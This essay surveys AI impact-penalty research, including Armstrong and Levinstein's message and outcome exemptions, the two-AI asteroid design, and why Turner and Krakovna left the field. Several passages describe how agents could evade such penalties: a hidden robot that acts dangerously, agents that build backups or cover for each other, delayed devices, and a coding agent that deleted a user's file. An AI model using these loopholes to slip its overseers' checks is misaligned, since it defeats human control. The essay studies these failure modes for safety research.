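Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, defended limited agents in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). The alternative was an AI that pursues *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Bensinger granted that such an AI might be easier to build than a limited agent. But he didn't think anyone could get it working within a year or two of learning how to build AGI, and he feared that developers would have no longer than that. He also thought that a rushed version that was 95% correct would be far more likely to cause suffering on a vast scale than an equally rushed AI that only copied strawberries and didn't model its operators.

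Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought those suffering scenarios were unlikely and hoped that researchers would understand alignment before anyone could build AGI. Another researcher, John Wentworth, distinguished two ways an AI's idea of human values could be "95% correct". An AI whose idea is 5% off everywhere would still do reasonably well, but one whose idea is wildly wrong in 5% of situations could be disastrous. An impact measure with a few gaps has the second kind of error.

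Wentworth also doubted that anyone could define limited impact without a lot of information about values. Bensinger suggested limiting what the AI *thinks about* instead. For example, it might think only about the contents of one five-cubic-foot space, where it would build a tiny factory or a machine for scanning brains. Wentworth answered that an AI building nanotechnology in a small space and ignoring everything outside could give off as much heat as a nuclear weapon. Bensinger said he meant an AI only slightly smarter than people, working in a sealed space, perhaps in Antarctica, while people watched for toxic waste. He thought they'd have a good chance of catching by-products like this, because the AI wouldn't have designed them to escape notice. He didn't know how researchers could learn to restrict an AI's thoughts this way.

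Bensinger's plan avoids some of the conflict by having the AI build a factory in a small space and leaving people to use it to change the world. But a penalty that counted what people did with the factory would still discourage the AI from building it, so designers would have to exempt those consequences somehow.

Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, distinguished AI that is "safe for general use" from AI that is safe enough for reducing existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. AUP aims mainly to prevent catastrophes, so an agent that is safe only because of AUP may still cause serious lesser harm. People shouldn't risk that harm to invent a better widget or advance someone's career, but they might accept it to prevent human extinction. However, work on existential risks is also the work most likely to require the power that AUP penalises.

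### Exempting a message or an outcome

Armstrong and Levinstein thought designers could describe the large effect they wanted much more easily than all the effects they feared. The designers could then write an exception for the effect they wanted.

One option is to exempt whatever message O the AI sends. With V again standing for a set of values on the long list of coarse facts, the measure becomes

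R = the largest value of |P(V if the AI is on and O goes out) − P(V if the AI is off and O goes out)|, over all possible V

If the AI is off, a random generator sends a message instead, so there is always some chance that O, the AI's message, goes out anyway. The penalty compares the cases where the AI is on and off, and the message's effects cancel out because they appear in both. The AI still incurs a penalty for anything else it does, such as escaping from its computer. Nothing makes the message itself safe, as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged, and a capable AI could do a lot of harm with a persuasive message.

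Designers could instead exempt an outcome from the penalty. In one example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and people later announce whether it outperformed all the others. If the AI is off, a random process picks the stock and succeeds one time in a thousand. The penalty compares only worlds in which people announce success. An AI that picks well leaves the world looking as it would after a lucky guess, so it incurs almost no penalty. If it took over the economy to make its stock win, the world would look very different and the penalty would be large.

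Armstrong and Levinstein called this AI a "probability pump" because it makes something likely that could have happened anyway. They wanted the outcome to have a reasonable chance of happening without the AI, so that the comparison world is an ordinary one. This is reassuring, but it also limits what the AI can do. A random process might pick the best stock, but it won't produce a cure for cancer. The quantilizer has a similar weakness.

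### Aiming a laser at an asteroid

Another proposal has two AIs jointly produce an effect that neither would produce alone. Armstrong introduced it in *High impact from low impact* (2015), and his paper with Levinstein calls the AIs Alice and Bob. In the example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people can deflect it with a laser if they know the right x- and y-coordinates.

Suppose deflecting the asteroid has an impact of 1,000, a correct answer is worth 1, and λ is 0.01.

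1. A single AI that supplied both coordinates would score 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9. It does nothing, and the asteroid hits.
2. The designers instead ask Alice for the x-coordinate and Bob for the y-coordinate. Alice's score counts only the cases in which something scrambles Bob's answer, however unlikely she thinks they are.
3. In those cases, the laser almost certainly misses. If a scrambled y-coordinate has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, Alice's expected impact is 0.001 and her score is 0.99999. She gives the correct x-coordinate.
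4. Bob's score works the same way, so he gives the correct y-coordinate.
5. In reality, nothing scrambles either answer, and the laser hits the asteroid.

One reader objected that Alice must see some chance of people getting the right y-coordinate from another source. With these numbers, that chance would have to be above 10% to stop her. Another reader asked why designers would use two AIs if they can make one act on an assumption it knows is false. Armstrong answered that "deflect the asteroid without undue impact on the world" is hard to define, and that the design needs only low impact and a false assumption, which both seemed easier to him.

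The main weakness is that Alice's penalty ignores every case in which Bob's answer gets through, including the real one. In *High impact from low impact continued* (2015), Armstrong pointed out that Alice could therefore build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob's answer is scrambled and does something dangerous if it isn't, which he called a critical flaw. He suggested also requiring that even a superintelligent observer of Alice's output be unable to tell that Bob's status had affected it. He thought this idea had potential but still had holes.

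Alice also acts as if the asteroid will hit, so she has no reason to avoid harm that would appear only after the collision date. One reader imagined her running a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers, selling only to people who wouldn't ask for their money back before then.

In a comment on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Kosoy questioned whether the design was useful even for aiming a laser at an asteroid. If the designers can supply a mathematical model of both, they need only an AI that solves mathematical problems. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, a "correct" coordinate could affect the world in a way the designers hadn't foreseen.

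The design is also hard to extend beyond sending numbers. If Alice and Bob were robots that could walk around, each would see that the other was working, and their behavior would be unpredictable. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having Alice form general rules, such as "don't take over the world", on the assumption that Bob is off, and then apply them when he is on. But the rule "do nothing if Bob is off and start a nuclear war if he is on" also has low impact when Bob is off, and they had no easy way to exclude such rules. In the discussion of *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015), Armstrong accepted that Alice's two aims conflict once Bob is on, because the correct coordinate then has a large impact.

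### Competition between developers

These designs depend on developers using the penalty. Turner worried that competition would push them to drop it. A penalty takes time to program and needs extra computing power, and loosening it slowly lengthens training.

A penalty would be most useful in a period when developers know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. Turner called this an unfavourable game, because everyone loses as soon as one developer loosens the penalty too far or discards it. If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one does within five years is about 92%. At 1% a year, it is still about 39%.

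The risk therefore depends heavily on how long this period lasts. Low-impact agents can't easily shorten it, because stopping other developers would have a large impact. They might help people do alignment research, or governments might stop the race by law. If neither happened in time, someone would need to carry out a pivotal act, and the impact penalty would hinder low-impact agents from doing so.

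### Two agents that cover for each other

Running several low-impact agents also creates a measurement problem, which *Low impact* credits to Armstrong. Suppose two agents share a task that would have an impact of 1,000 if finished, and each is ready to take over the whole job if the other stops.

| What happens | Total change to the world |
|---|---|
| Both agents work | 1,000 |
| Only the first agent works | 1,000 |
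| Only the second agent works | 1,000 |
| Neither works | 0 |

Each of the two agents compares what happens if it works with what happens if it does nothing. The total change to the world is 1,000 in both cases, because the other agent would still complete the task, so each agent counts its own impact as zero. At λ = 0.01, a single agent would incur a penalty of 10 and refuse the task, but the pair completes it without a penalty.

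An agent could create this situation by building its own backup. The two would do only what the agent would have done alone, so building the backup might not count as an extra impact. Each could then count its own impact as zero because the other was ready to act in its place. Designers could make the agent consider its impact over all its future tasks, but it would then have a reason to stabilise the weather in advance or influence which tasks people gave it, as in Filan's ice-age example.

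People can also act as the backup. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never started, its designers would probably notice the failure and switch on an identical AI. One critic pointed out that if both AIs would destroy the world, the outcome is much the same as the baseline, so destroying it counts as low impact. A delay before the second attempt might not help, because if the designers would wait three months, each AI could build a device that goes off after four.

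Armstrong and Levinstein proposed making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they do. In the backup case, each agent would assume that the other is off and would count the full 1,000. But the same assumption fails when a task needs both agents:

| What each agent assumes about the other | Impact it counts if either can do the whole task | Impact it counts if the task needs both |
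|---|---|---|
| The other works as usual | 0 | 1,000 |
| The other is off | 1,000 | 0 |

Alice and Bob can deflect an asteroid together because each has zero measured impact when the other is off. The same measure would let two agents release chemicals that are harmless apart and poisonous together. Penalising each agent for its larger impact, whether that occurs with the other on or off, would prevent this, but it would also stop Alice and Bob from deflecting the asteroid. This penalty is harder to calculate with more agents. With 20, each agent would have to consider 524,288 combinations of the others being on or off.

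Armstrong and Levinstein called their fix a patch for one problem. They warned that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of any more reasons it's unsafe, which doesn't mean it's safe.

Developers already run agents in groups. In 2026, Anthropic ran several swarms of agents that each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. If one agent in such a group stopped, another could often finish its work, so a penalty calculated separately for each agent might miss most of what the group did.

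### Gradual drift

Low-impact agents could also change the world a great deal without working together. At λ = 0.01, an agent whose task score can't exceed 1 will accept an impact of at most 100. If impacts simply add up, ten agents at that limit have a total impact of 1,000, the same as that of openly seizing the world's resources.

Filan wasn't sure that an AI whose choice of breakfast decides a close election should count as low impact, because an agent that may influence many close decisions could have a lot of control over how the world turns out.

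Turner worried that limiting each agent's impact wouldn't prevent the kind of gradual failure Christiano had described. In that scenario, AI makes the world change faster and faster, and people understand less and less of what is happening. They depend on AI to get anything done and can't slow down because they don't expect anyone else to. Eventually they lose the ability to choose their future, even if no single agent does anything drastic.

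Turner quoted a broader argument from Christiano, who wanted AI to help people negotiate agreements, improve their institutions and manage new technologies. Christiano asked what "low impact" could mean for an AI with that job, since the bad outcomes don't obviously involve more change than the good ones. He thought low impact suited a world in which people could build an AI that would quickly transform everything, had all decided not to, and mainly feared doing it by accident. He considered such a situation coherent but unlikely and unprecedented, though it might be the best hope for someone very pessimistic about other approaches to alignment.

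This is a strong argument against relying on impact penalties to get the world through a period of rapid change. The argument matters less for an agent with a narrow job, because an AI that filters spam shouldn't shut down the internet, however fast everything else is changing.

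## Why research declined after 2021 and what its originators concluded

Turner and Krakovna led much of the research on impact penalties, and by 2023 both were working on other subjects. The field was always small, so it's harder to say how far it declined as a whole.

### How much work there was

The table below counts papers that propose, test or review a general impact penalty. It leaves out forum posts, penalties for breaking particular rules, and penalties for departing from a trusted policy. The two papers from 2020, Krakovna and colleagues' *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* and Turner's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, both appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Some authors date Armstrong and Levinstein's paper to 2015 and others to 2017, and the table uses 2017.

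| Year | Papers | Lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | Amodei and colleagues |
| 2017 | 1 | Armstrong and Levinstein |
| 2018 | 1 | Krakovna and colleagues |
| 2019 | 1 | Turner and colleagues |
| 2020 | 2 | Krakovna and colleagues; Turner and colleagues |
| 2021 | 1 | Lindner and colleagues |
| 2022 | 1 | Turner and colleagues |
| 2023 | 1 | Naiff and Goel |
| 2024 | 0 | |
| 2025 | 1 | Nayebi |
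| 2026 | 1 | Overman and Bayati |

Seven of these papers are from the six years up to 2021 and four are from the five years since, so the rate fell by about a third, from 1.2 a year to 0.8. Two more papers from 2022 or later would erase the difference. The list is also hand-picked, and a database search would find more, especially in robotics and automated planning, where researchers often study "negative side effects" without mentioning impact measures. So the count doesn't establish a large decline.

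Turner or Krakovna led five of the six papers from 2018 to 2022 and none of the later ones. This change in authorship is clearer than the change in the number of papers.

Forum posts show the same change. An index of TurnTrout's posts lists a 15-part series on impact, which he finished in 2020. His other series on AI safety cover power-seeking (11 posts), correctable AI (4), how trained agents acquire values (12) and a network that solves mazes (4). The series on values and mazes, from 2022 and 2023, contain no posts on impact measures.

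### From proposals to reviews

Armstrong posted his early impact measures on LessWrong in 2012 and later developed the idea with Levinstein. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues presented side effects as a practical problem for machine-learning researchers. The busiest period began in 2018, when Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability and Turner proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP). In an early post, Turner had judged that no existing measure was good enough for an arbitrarily powerful agent.

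Krakovna told AXRP that she saw Armstrong and Levinstein's paper as a more philosophical exploration of impact. She wanted to see what a measure would do in a specific example, because otherwise the idea didn't feel grounded to her. The gridworlds let researchers test measures this way.

The two papers from 2020 were attempts to fix weaknesses in that work. Turner's paper addressed the small size of the gridworlds by using SafeLife, where an agent earned reward for destroying red patterns and finishing the level. Fragile green patterns were in the way, and the reward included no penalty for disturbing them. An agent trained with AUP mostly avoided the green patterns and still destroyed the red ones. The AUP penalty needed only one auxiliary goal, which the system generated without human help.

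Krakovna had come to think that relative reachability was intuitively appealing but a bit ad hoc, so in her paper she justified the formula by starting from why side effects matter at all. She argued that they matter because people will later want other things done in the same place. For example, a broken vase matters because someone may want to put flowers in it.

The agent therefore gets extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks. This reward alone would give it a reason to stop a person from eating the sushi, since a later task might involve sushi. To prevent that, the agent gets credit for a future task only if a second, imaginary agent could also do the task had the first agent done nothing. If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent gets no credit for remaining able to do tasks that need it.

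Krakovna turned this into a test for any impact measure: if an agent has no task reward, following the baseline should be optimal. She proved that her method passes in worlds without randomness, where it gives the same penalty as relative reachability. It can fail in worlds with randomness. If there is a 10% chance that someone will come in and eat the sushi, the agent should leave it alone whether or not the person comes, but an average over the two cases doesn't describe either. She didn't find a satisfactory solution.

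The later papers were mostly about unsolved problems. Lindner and colleagues surveyed the difficulties in 2021, and Naiff and Goel reviewed the field in 2023.

### Doubts in 2019

Some people doubted the research even while it was growing. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated grants, recommended one for Turner in 2019 but thought that work on impact measures was very unlikely to produce much concrete progress on the central problems of alignment. TurnTrout quoted Habryka's note on the grant at length in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. Habryka wrote that several other researchers shared his view, and that he was endorsing Turner's approach to research, not the topic. If other people he trusted hadn't been excited about the work, he would have worried that the grant might draw attention away from better approaches, and he would not have recommended it, or at least not such a large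 one.

One note can't show what funders in general thought. It does show that doubt about the topic didn't stop this grant.

Turner responded by asking people for their best reasons for pessimism. His own list, written in five minutes, included the point that even a complete solution probably wouldn't help anyone specify human values. In the resulting discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one contributor said that a solution to alignment would probably include an impact measure, but that working on the measure separately didn't seem to bring the solution closer. They still favoured the research, because relative reachability had shown how much an agent's description of the world depends on values. Designers might learn something by asking people how different two outcomes are, not only which is better.

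Krakovna was most worried about irrelevant details such as the positions of air molecules. Her next concern was *butterfly effects*, large consequences that are hard to predict. She noted that people count only the predictable effects they are considered responsible for, but an agent that did the same might have a reason to deliberately cause effects it doesn't count. If nobody solved these problems, a penalty would block harmless actions along with harmful ones. She thought the most informative next step was to try impact measures outside gridworlds, for example in Atari games.

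*Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* also concluded that the measures weren't very promising, either for giving an AI the right objective or for making a trained AI pursue it. But a better understanding of impact might help people check an AI whose designers had separated its goal from its general problem-solving ability. They could examine the goal for mistakes and check that the problem-solving part didn't favour some goals over others.

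### Turner's change of mind

At the end of his series in 2020, TurnTrout wrote that he was "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. His main reasons were competition between developers and gradual drift.

Turner valued the research mainly as *deconfusion*, making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. For example, someone might argue that AI won't seek power because chimpanzees don't try to take over the planet. Turner's work on power replaced this argument with the more exact question of whether most reward functions make taking over the planet the best policy. Chimpanzees don't act optimally, so their behaviour doesn't settle the question.

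He thought the research had also clarified what people mean by impact. A bomb that destroys a city has a large impact because it ruins people's lives. If the same bomb went off in an empty desert, hardly anyone would care, even though it would move a lot of sand.

Around that time, Turner said he broadly shared the pessimism about using impact measures but not about studying them, since the results kept surprising him. He expected to finish his PhD in about two years and thought he might then change subject.

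TurnTrout worked on impact from spring 2018 to June 2022, according to his research page. In an essay on finishing his PhD, he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", though he still thought it was cool that preserving an agent's ability to pursue one arbitrary goal could make the agent cautious. He wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking "way earlier".

Part of his explanation had little to do with AUP. He said he had chosen comfortable problems with clear boundaries because it felt good to prove theorems, whether or not they were useful. In 2019, Filan had advised him to draw up a picture of the whole alignment problem. He didn't feel ready and told himself it made more sense to read more papers first.

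In early 2022, another researcher, Quintin Pope, got Turner interested in how people come to have the values they do. Their work became *shard theory*, which describes people and trained AIs as having many goals that different situations activate, instead of one fixed goal. Turner gave this line of thinking only about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution to alignment. But as he became more hopeful about it, his optimism about AUP and several other approaches fell.

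He found it odd that shard theory hadn't given him any specific new objection to AUP. He suspected that he had been clinging to "it could work" because he had nothing better, and that a new reason for hope had made it easier to admit how little he expected from AUP.

A researcher who had also left the topic agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion. They were more positive about Turner's theory of power, which had helped persuade machine-learning researchers that alignment was hard. Turner doubted that anyone would ever look back and say that alignment might not have been solved without the theory.

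By October 2024, TurnTrout was giving a different reason why the research hadn't mattered. He had expected the path to AGI to be longer and to run through robots and reinforcement learning in simulated games. Instead, AI learned language and the concepts that come with it. The worry about a robot breaking vases to clean a floor faster now seemed "quaint" to him. A robot that understood the request might still break a vase out of clumsiness, but he found it hard to imagine one breaking it because it took the request too literally.

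The 2026 tests of coding agents suggest that this was too optimistic. The agent that emptied a user's source file could presumably have explained why that was a bad idea. Understanding language makes such mistakes easier to avoid, but agents still sometimes make them.

Turner didn't give up on AUP completely. He wrote that it "has not yet mattered for AGI" but might one day help train language-model agents to check with people before taking high-impact actions, though he added that simply asking the agent to check in might be enough. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in its profile *Alex Turner* that he now works at Google DeepMind on training *invariants* into models. These are behaviours that should stay the same when irrelevant details change.

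### What the others concluded

Krakovna was still interested in impact measures when she spoke to AXRP in May 2021, but she had become less confident about several parts of them. In 2019 she had thought it might be impossible for a measure to be both useful and independent of human values, and by 2021 she thought it was probably impossible.

She had also changed her mind about the baseline. Her first paper favoured comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but this baseline penalises the shopping robot for closing the door it opened. Another option is to compare the real world with one in which the agent never acted, but once the agent has worked for years, the two may have little in common. Designers could reset the comparison whenever the agent finished part of its task, but she found this ad hoc and thought there might be no elegant answer.

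She was more confident about the other half of the formula, and expected the best possible measure to involve changes in the available options, as relative reachability and AUP both do.

Like Turner, she valued the ideas even if nobody built them into an AGI. Work on impact had shown that preventing harm can conflict with leaving people free to do what they want, as when an agent stops a person from eating sushi in order to preserve it. An AI that learns its whole objective from people would face the same conflict, but it would be harder to see. She therefore thought the test cases for impact measures could also test learned objectives.

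Filan asked how her research might do harm. She answered that an impact measure could give people a false sense of security. Developers might see it work in tests, leave out some other safeguard, and deploy an AI that then finds a way around the measure.

Krakovna's publications since then have been on other subjects. Among them, dblp lists a 2022 paper on AIs that learn the wrong goal from a correct specification and a 2023 paper on power-seeking in trained agents. MATS's page *Victoria Krakovna* lists side effects among her past research. She now studies deceptive AI, including how often models scheme against their developers, and uses *honeypots*, situations that tempt a model to misbehave when doing so seems safe.

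This later work is relevant to her earlier subject because an AI that learns the wrong goal from a correct specification might also ignore an impact penalty.

Armstrong had also become more doubtful by 2021, when he argued that nobody can define a large or dangerous change without referring to human values. Yudkowsky had criticised particular penalties since 2012, but in 2022 he still wanted a limited AI to perform a pivotal act.

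### Why they stopped

The objections don't explain well why research declined when it did. Yudkowsky had raised some of them in 2012, the 2019 discussion covered many more, and Armstrong published the subagent problem in 2020. Turner accepted much of the criticism that year but continued his work for another two years, and when he lost hope in AUP, he couldn't name a new objection.

A failed experiment doesn't explain the decline either. SafeLife was close to the kind of test Krakovna had asked for in 2019, and she called the results encouraging. In 2021 she wanted someone to run a test in a more realistic setting, a room with ordinary objects in it.

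The rise of language models fits Turner's 2024 account better than his 2022 one. He doesn't mention them as a reason for leaving in his essay on the PhD, and he ended the work some months before ChatGPT came out. They probably help explain why so few people took up the subject afterwards, because a model that can describe a plan's side effects in plain English makes a formula based on random goals look less necessary.

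The best-supported explanation for the decline is that a few researchers moved to other topics. Turner and Krakovna led most of the papers, so their departures were enough to stop most of the work. The objections probably made it easier for them to leave and harder to attract successors. But Turner's reasons are much better documented than Krakovna's, so this explanation relies heavily on his account of his own motives.

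If this explanation is right, the decline is weak evidence about whether impact penalties work. Researchers didn't run a decisive test and abandon the idea when it failed. They also didn't solve the subagent problem or find a baseline that satisfied them.

### Where the aim survives

Researchers have started using impact regularization again, but in a smaller role. Nayebi ranks a version of AUP below other safeguards, and Overman and Bayati use a similar penalty to choose between actions a language-model agent has already proposed. In 2020, Turner was trying to restrain a superhuman agent with the penalty alone, which neither of these designs attempts.

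Developers have also put the aim into written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says that when a model works on its own, the agreed limits should cover which side effects are acceptable, such as spending money or changing files. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, and to report that it can't do a task rather than get around a safeguard. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 similarly tells models to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

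These rules rely on the model to judge which side effects people would mind, instead of using a baseline, a distance and λ. This is much as Christiano suggested when he argued for learning what is important instead of measuring what is big. It avoids the problem with planets and air molecules, but the restraint then depends on the model judging well and following the rule, and a formula can't guarantee either.
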